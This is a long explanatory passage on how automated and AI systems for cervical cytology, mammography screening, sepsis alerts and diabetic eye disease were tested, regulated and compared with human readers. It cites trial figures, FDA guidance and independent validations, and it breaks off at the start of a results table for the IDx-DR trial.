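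The British government's health research programme then paid for an independent trial, MAVARIC. Between March 2006 and February 2009, a Manchester laboratory received samples from 73,266 women. It assigned about a third to manual reading only and the rest to both manual and machine-assisted reading. The AutoPap had by then become the FocalPoint, which still ranked slides and also showed the screener the ten most suspicious fields of view on each. The trial also used a rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System, which showed 22 fields and did not rank slides. With either machine, the screener searched the whole slide only if something in those fields looked abnormal.

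Screeners did the machine-assisted reading first and left no ink marks on the slides. A coordinator then put each slide back among the routine ones, so the manual reader could not tell that anyone had seen it. The worse of the two results determined the woman's care, so a machine-assisted reading could lead to more tests but could not cancel a manual reader's finding. This protected patients much as shadow use would have.

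The main outcome was CIN2+ confirmed by biopsy. Nobody knows how many women had CIN2+ that both readings missed, but the comparison does not need that number. If D women have the disease, and machine-assisted reading finds a of them and manual reading finds m, the ratio of the two sensitivities is

(a/D) / (m/D) = a/m

and D cancels out.

The ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95), so machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading. (The full report prints the lower limit as 0.85, which looks like a misprint because it would make the interval lopsided.) If manual reading catches 79% of CIN2+ cases, as the researchers assumed, machine-assisted reading catches about 73%, so it misses about 63 more per 1,000 women with CIN2+. Specificity rose by only 0.6%.

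Screeners got through 60 to 80% more slides a day with the machines. But equipment costs used up the savings, and each case of CIN2+ cost about the same to find with the machines (£2,892) as without them (£2,838). Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing automation, but said they would reconsider if there were conclusive evidence that the loss of sensitivity had been resolved and the cost-effectiveness had improved.

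### Where the missed cases were lost

Letting the machine clear slides alone, the step American regulators had treated so cautiously, does not seem to explain most of the losses. The trial could check this because a person also read those slides. The FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides as needing no review, and these contained 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases, compared with about 22% if it had chosen them at random. Kitchener and colleagues put the figure below 1% for routine screening samples.

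The 3.1% is higher because the researchers added samples from colposcopy clinics, which examine women who already have signs of a problem, to get more abnormal slides. The American label excluded "high risk" slides, and these results suggest the exclusion was sensible. But both percentages come from small counts. The trial found 707 cases of CIN2+ among women whose slides had both readings. If slides from about half of those cases went through the FocalPoint, 3.1% is about 11 women, and 1% is three or four.

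Most of the loss came from screeners not recognising abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. To find the cause, two pathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator re-examined the fields of view from cases where the readings had disagreed and a biopsy had found CIN2+. They did not know the earlier results, and the researchers had mixed in ten cases on which the readings agreed. Many of the abnormalities the screeners missed were low-grade on the slide, although the biopsy found something worse.

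Kitchener and colleagues do not establish why trained screeners overlooked abnormal cells in the fields they were shown. A screener who searches a whole slide may see the same mild change many times, whereas ten selected fields may show it only once. The screeners also found the machine-assisted work more monotonous and preferred manual reading. Whatever the cause, keeping a person in the process did not make it safer than the machine's decisions alone. The machine was reliable when it cleared slides alone, and the missed cases were on slides where it chose the fields and a person judged them.

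The researchers therefore rejected machine-assisted reading but thought that letting the machine clear slides deserved further consideration, perhaps with a quick human check for quality control. Letting the machine clear slides also saved money. They estimated that reading those slides by hand would be better value only if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ found.

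### Why the two studies disagree

The American study found that the machine improved screening, and the English trial found that it made screening worse. They tested different things, however.

| | AutoPap study (1998) | MAVARIC (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | Conventional smears | Liquid-based |
| What the screener examined with the machine | The whole slide, for about 75% of slides | 10 or 22 fields, then the whole slide if any looked abnormal |
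| Quality control, manual reading | Random 10% reread | Quick review of slides passed as normal |
| Quality control with the machine | Top-ranked 15% reread | Quick review |
| Final yardstick | Expert review of disputed slides | Biopsy |

The comparator differed most in its quality control. In the American study, the machine's side reread more slides than the manual side and chose them better. This could explain some or all of its advantage, and leaving a quarter of the slides unread may have added nothing or even caused a few cases to be missed. Willis and colleagues point out that the study changed the first reading and the quality control at the same time, so its results cannot separate their effects. In Manchester, the machine's side had no such advantage in quality control.

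Slide preparation may also have helped the manual readers in Manchester, leaving the machine less room to improve on them. To make a liquid-based slide, the laboratory first rinses the cells into a fluid and removes much of the blood and mucus, which makes the cells easier to see. After English laboratories adopted this method, the share of samples they could not read fell from 9% to 2.9%.

The endpoint matters because experts reviewing a disputed slide can say what the cells look like, but a biopsy shows whether the woman has the disease. In its guidance, the FDA ranked the patient's eventual outcome as the best endpoint, biopsy second and a refereed second microscope review last, though it accepted the last for machines that read conventional smears.

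The newer machine's narrow view cannot fully explain the disagreement. In *The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System*, Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues (2009) tested the same FocalPoint model in the United States and found that it raised sensitivity for high-grade changes from 65.7% to 85.3%. That trial again used the machine to direct quality control and expert review to determine the correct diagnosis. A smaller study that Kitchener and colleagues cite instead had liquid-based slides read both manually and with the ThinPrep machine, and checked the results against biopsies. Manual reading caught 86.8% of high-grade disease and machine-assisted reading 81.1%, a gap close to Manchester's. The comparator and the endpoint therefore seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement, although no study has varied them one at a time.

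### A different first test

While researchers argued over who should read the slides, another test was making the first reading unnecessary for many women. Virtually all cervical cancer results from infection with high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), and a laboratory can test a sample for the virus. The FDA's *COBAS HPV TEST* (2014) records the approval of one such test on 24 April 2014 for first-line screening of women aged 25 and over. New Zealand's screening unit, NSU (2015), called the same change a natural next step because HPV testing detects precancerous changes better than slide reading does. Screening by slide alone continues, and AACC, the American clinical chemists' association, lists it alongside HPV testing and a combination of the two.

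Where HPV testing comes first, a laboratory may read slides only to decide which infected women need a closer examination, and software can do this too. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 1,839 HPV-positive women in which virus typing combined with computer-read slides would have led to referral for 92% of those with CIN3 or worse, compared with 89% with standard reading.

This is a new operating domain for a machine that clears slides alone. The FocalPoint's miss rate of under 1% came from routine samples, mostly from women without the virus, and its misses rose when the researchers added women with known problems. A laboratory that now reads slides only from infected women could not rely on the old figure. The FDA's present category for AI slide readers, *digital cervical cytology slide imaging system with artificial intelligence algorithm*, does not include systems that clear slides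 alone. It covers systems that select areas of interest for a person to interpret, and most of the Manchester screeners' misses occurred at that interpretation step.

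## Mammograms: software that decides how many radiologists look

American breast clinics adopted software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists years before anyone had measured whether it helped in routine use. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, in which a radiologist looks for small masses, distorted tissue and specks of calcium. Fewer than one screening examination in a hundred shows a cancer. Some European programmes have two radiologists read each examination independently (double reading), while American clinics usually rely on one.

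### Computer-aided detection

The FDA approved computer-aided detection, or CAD, for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

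The first large study of CAD in routine use appeared in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The seven facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after.

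These radiologists were new to CAD and worked with film, so the results might not apply to experienced users reading digital mammograms. A study published in 2015 compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference to the results.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
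| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD. It is also the least certain, since it comes from a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD on the harder cases. By then CAD was costing American patients and insurers more than $400 million a year.

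An English trial tested the same technology as a replacement for the second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that 31,057 women were assigned to have their mammograms read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or, in most cases, both ways. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, though one reader with CAD recalled slightly more women. So CAD may have been a tolerable substitute for a second radiologist, even though it did not measurably improve the work of a single one.

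### Why the early studies misled

The evidence for approval came from selected mammograms, including reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of images with and without the software. These sets usually contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. Suppose half the images show a cancer, and the software marks every cancer but puts four marks on each image. About one mark in eight is then correct, so it is worth a radiologist's time to check them all. In routine screening, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each correct one. They had to dismiss almost every mark, and could dismiss a real cancer by mistake.

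Radiologists also treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. In one large reader study, they were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, at least when the lesion contained no calcium. Counting how many cancers the software marks doesn't measure this harm.

Newer software, which learns from very large collections of mammograms, has a similar gap between the laboratory and the clinic. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, cites a review in which the software scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in laboratory reader studies, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When researchers ran the software on consecutive screening mammograms and compared it with what radiologists had decided at the time, the two did about equally well. Radiologists may do worse in a laboratory, where they know that no patient depends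 on the answer.

### How the Swedish trial worked

Researchers at Lund University ran a randomised trial inside Sweden's ordinary screening programme instead of using prepared sets. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

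Two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the AI group, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, much as CAD had done.

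The software therefore decided only how many radiologists read each examination. If it gave a cancer a low score, the woman lost the second reader but still had the first. This limited both the harm of a bad score and the savings. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the scheme could remove at most half of the readings, and it removed 44%.

### What it found

The trial's results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for all participants, a 29% increase with AI.

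Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The results had to wait for the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening.

| | AI group | Control group |
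|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, number | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the trial had to show that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was less than 1.2 times the control group's. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method narrowly passed. Lund University and the press reported 12% fewer interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with 18% more, so nobody yet knows whether the method reduces interval cancers.

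The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The reported rates imply about 340 out of 422 in the AI group and 265 out of 358 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers turned up in the following two years.

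Most of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Earlier detection is useful if the cancer would have grown in the meantime. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and diagnosing them leads only to needless treatment. Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening* reports that 68 women in the AI group and 45 in the control group had in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and include many of the slow-growing ones. That difference accounts for 23 of the 75 extra cancers. Most of the rest were invasive, so harmless cancers are unlikely to explain the whole gain, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how much of it they explain.

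### Why wait for interval cancers?

The quick way to test mammogram software is to compare its answers with radiologists' answers. But if the radiologists' answers count as the truth, a cancer that they missed and the software flagged counts as a false alarm, and a cancer that both missed counts as a correct answer. Software tested this way can never score better than the radiologists, even if it is more accurate.

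An interval cancer is diagnosed after the screening, whatever the first reader thought. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Finding more harmless cancers raises a clinic's detection rate but doesn't lower its interval cancer rate.

The drawback is that many interval cancers were not visible on the screening images. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). In a Norwegian review of 46 such cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*,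 radiologists classed 17% as clearly missed, 41% as invisible, and the rest as in between.

This makes MASAI's margin looser than it sounds. If the Swiss share also holds in Sweden, about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers were visible at screening. A 20% margin allows about 19 more interval cancers, and all of these would have to be visible ones, because changing who reads the images doesn't affect cancers that nobody can see. The margin would therefore have allowed avoidable misses to rise by about 65%. This figure is rough, since software may pick up signs that radiologists can't see even with hindsight, but the margin for reading mistakes is clearly wider than 20%.

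The other drawback is that trials are slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results came out almost five years later. Software changes faster than that. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, reports that the programme decided to use AI based on tests of version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara and now runs version 2.1.0-B. A programme that waited for interval cancers before accepting each update would always be using old software. It could instead run the new version on stored images from women whose outcomes are already known, and check that their cancers score at least as high as before. This takes days rather than years, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores and marks.

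### What MASAI left untested

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, listed the trial's limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Like the AutoPap study, it also changed two things at once, since the software set the number of readers and marked the images for them. The marks may have produced most of the extra detections, in which case the scores mainly saved labour.

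MASAI's main limitation is that a radiologist still looked at every image, so it is not direct evidence that software can clear a woman alone. It is good evidence for the arrangement it tested, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening. Britain is running a trial first, called EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that EDITH had begun recruiting and would invite nearly 700,000 women.

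### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* uses data from Norway to estimate how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the images with the lowest scores. Researchers ran the software on past examinations, including 5,977 in which radiologists had found cancer, and counted how many of those cancers it would have cleared at different thresholds. The last column below is calculated from their counts and compares each row with the one above it.

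| Share of examinations cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost | Additional examinations cleared per additional cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 460 |

Clearing the first half of examinations misses very few cancers, but the miss rate rises with each further step. A programme that goes from clearing 80% of examinations to clearing 90% misses one more cancer for every 460 additional examinations cleared, about fifty times the rate for the first half.

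The Danish programme had earlier run a simulation on 114,421 past examinations, and its results also depended heavily on which images the software handled alone. When the software assessed all of them, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, it raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with 2,107 for the radiologists. In a second version, the software cleared only low-risk images and recalled only women with extremely high scores, and radiologists read the rest. This version had a sensitivity of 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists alone, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than they did.

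The Capital Region was more cautious when it introduced the software in November 2021. For low-risk images, the software replaces the first radiologist, but a second one still reads them. Over the next 13 months, the software classified 53,438 examinations as low-risk, about two thirds of the total. The radiologists recalled 215 of these women and found 14 cancers.

Without the last human reader, the programme would have missed those 14 cancers, but it would also have avoided 201 false alarms and saved 53,438 readings, or about 3,800 per cancer. Vejborg estimates that a reading takes one to three minutes, so each of these cancers took between 64 and 190 hours of radiologists' time to find. She also points out that all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Only the radiologists had the earlier images for comparison.

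Giving the software the earlier images may not be enough to fix the problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, in which adding earlier scans did not significantly improve the software's overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is averaged over every examination, so it could easily fail to show a benefit for 14 women in 53,000.

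The Danish programme as a whole found cancer in 0.82% of examinations after the change, up from 0.70% before. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, partly because women in the later period had generally waited longer since their last screening, which gives cancers more time to grow. But detection also rose among women who had waited about 28 to 32 months, from 0.64% to 0.96%, so the longer wait probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

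A Spanish study went further and tested letting software alone clear mammograms on new patients. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues studied 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, low-risk examinations counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, says in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination also went through standard double reading. The two strategies can therefore be compared on the same women.

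The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, and recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. For every 1,000 women, that is one more cancer and about six more false alarms. Because nobody read the images the AI cleared, the extra cancers must have come from AI-supported reading of the rest. They may offset some cancers missed among the cleared images. The results for tomosynthesis are easier to interpret. The strategy cut readings by 65.5% while detection and recall stayed about the same, so AI-supported reading made up for any cancers missed among the cleared images.

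### Whether to remove the last reader

The best argument for clearing by software alone is that radiologists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts Britain's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. If a programme is so short of readers that reading low-risk images makes women wait months longer for screening, the delay may leave more cancers undetected than those readings find. False alarms also take up radiologists' time. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 single readings, so the 201 false alarms in the Danish low-risk group accounted for a substantial part of the time spent on that group.

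*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to save work, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. The review says that no trial has yet reported interval cancer results. MASAI has since reported them, but a radiologist still read every image in that trial, so its results do not overturn that conclusion. Elías-Cabot's team considers its approach potentially safe but wants more research on the legal and safety questions.

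A programme that stops reading low-risk images may also not notice if the software gets worse. Rereading a random sample, the usual safeguard, works badly when cancers are this rare. If the Capital Region reread 10% of its low-risk images, it would look at about 5,300 and expect to find one or two cancers. If the software began to miss twice as many, the sample would contain about three, which could easily happen by chance. A sudden jump in the share of images with low scores would reveal a gross fault, such as the image-format problem that ruined the kidney-scan model in Toronto. But if the software slowly became worse at recognising one kind of tumour, the first clear sign might be a rise in interval cancers up to two years later.

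## Clinical decision support and the first software to diagnose alone

American law treats medical software differently depending on whether a clinician can check its advice. If a doctor can see why a program recommends something and is meant to decide for themselves, the program may be exempt from regulation as a medical device, in which case its maker can sell it without the FDA's permission. Software that analyzes an image or makes a diagnosis on its own is a device, and its maker usually has to give the FDA evidence before selling it.

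Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that advises clinicians when a patient may have sepsis. It had not gone through an approval trial, and an independent test later found that it missed two thirds of cases. Before clinics could adopt IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image, it had to go through a trial with targets fixed in advance.

### The four criteria

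Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. It covers clinical decision support, which means software that helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains the four criteria that a program must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from monitors.
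2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendations, the intention being that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion excludes the AutoPap and all software that reads mammograms. It also separates single measurements from continuous ones, so a program may use one blood glucose result from a laboratory, but a program that analyses the readings of a continuous glucose monitor is a device. The third criterion excludes software for patients and, as the FDA reads it, software that gives a definite diagnosis or an instruction to treat.

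The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what data the program needs, how they developed it and how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the program tell the clinician when patient information is missing. In one FDA example, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases, but it still counts as a device, partly because clinicians cannot find out which variables influenced a recommendation.

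### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the previous version, from 2022, a program was a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense.

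The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such a program still fails the third criterion, so the leniency is a policy that the agency could withdraw. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate."

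For example, the FDA will not regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same program if the prediction is for an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody knows how far ahead the predicted event must be for a program to avoid review.

The 24-hour example reflects the FDA's view of urgent decisions, which the agency considered under the third criterion in 2022 and now considers under the fourth. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still counts against an exemption. The change makes little practical difference, but the new reasoning is clearer, because the exemption assumes that a clinician can check the advice, and a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to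 have time.

The FDA's warning about automation bias now also appears under the fourth criterion. The agency describes two kinds of error: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It believes that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA cites only one paper for this, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer evidence supports the basic concern. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, for example, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, though the experiment doesn't settle whether urgency makes the bias worse.

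### Intent and behaviour

The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends, but clinicians may behave differently and never open even a clear explanation. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes in practice. If doctors accept almost every recommendation, the model is in effect the primary decision-maker. The blog DocNotes (2026) accepts the principle that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real.

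An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were less likely to resist a wrong AI answer when they thought a cited source supported it. There were few such cases, but they give reason to doubt that showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation is enough to protect patients when the recommendation is bad.

The case for a lighter rule is strongest for simple software. Without a program that warns of a known interaction between two drugs, a busy doctor would have to rely on memory, and the doctor can check the warning by looking the interaction up. Requiring a review of each such program before sale would delay useful reminders and prevent little harm. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never set.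 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. A doctor can't check a risk score the way they can check a drug interaction. If a program gives a patient a score of 40 and the patient stays well, the score may have been wrong or the patient may have been lucky, so it takes a study of many patients to find out whether the program's scores are accurate.

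### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can have it alert staff when a patient's risk passes a threshold.

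Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers had tested it properly. The FDA's current guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices because they support urgent decisions, but the guidance is not legally binding.

The best-known independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%, and about one alert in eight was correct.

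The most important measure of a model that only advises is how many cases it finds that doctors would have been slow to treat. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, whereas the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

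Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. He called for more regulatory oversight, and for open models that hospitals can easily test and turn off.

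### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Three evaluations published in 2026 tested it:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that had retrained the model and were using its alerts.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a retrained version in shadow use at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system.
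- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed shadow use of the general version, without local retraining, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine.

| | Hospital visits | AUC per visit | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
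| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one. The hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues kept the original model running silently after the switch, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. The original's main weakness had been its loss of accuracy on those early predictions.

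Hospitals still can't copy each other's thresholds, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour if a blood count is missing, and that applied to 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The AUCs in the table may overstate how useful the model is to a nurse who receives its alerts. Tuttle and colleagues calculated theirs in the usual way, from one score per visit. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole visit. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When the researchers instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The model produced about 24 false alerts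 for each correct one.

Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local retraining may explain part of the difference from Tufts, and so may the method, since the Tufts figure averages separate results for each hour. Staff in the four health systems would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours.

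Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this and found that the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm can silence the model just before the patient develops sepsis. A hospital that silences alerts to spare its staff should test the model with the silencing on.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Across all visits, it was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients. Sepsis was most common among White patients, and the model was generally worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in groups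 where sepsis was more common.

None of these studies has a fully reliable count of misses. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and found 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. The definition used for the results in the table counts only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. A live alert can also prompt a doctor to order those cultures and antibiotics, which then makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

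Their study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. No approval had set a minimum performance for the original, so no one was required to turn it off after the poor results of 2021.

### How IDx-DR works

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

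With IDx-DR, patients can have the examination at their regular doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks whether they are good enough. It then looks for signs of damage, such as small bleeds, and reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The professional guideline for people with mild disease or none is another examination in a year.

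The specialist can correct a false alarm, but nobody reviews the photographs of patients the software clears. The AutoPap also cleared some slides without a human reader, but people diagnosed the rest. IDx-DR itself diagnoses every patient whose photographs it can read.

### The trial behind the authorisation

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, based partly on the trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial began, and the sites' existing staff operated it after four hours of training.

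The reference diagnosis came from a separate centre in Wisconsin that grades eye images for major clinical trials. Certified photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's photographs, along with a scan that shows swelling, so the graders could find disease that IDx-DR's photographs did not show.

Some participants came from a group recruited to increase the number of cases. About 32% of this group had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the others, and the published percentages are adjusted for this. Full results were available for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

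| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
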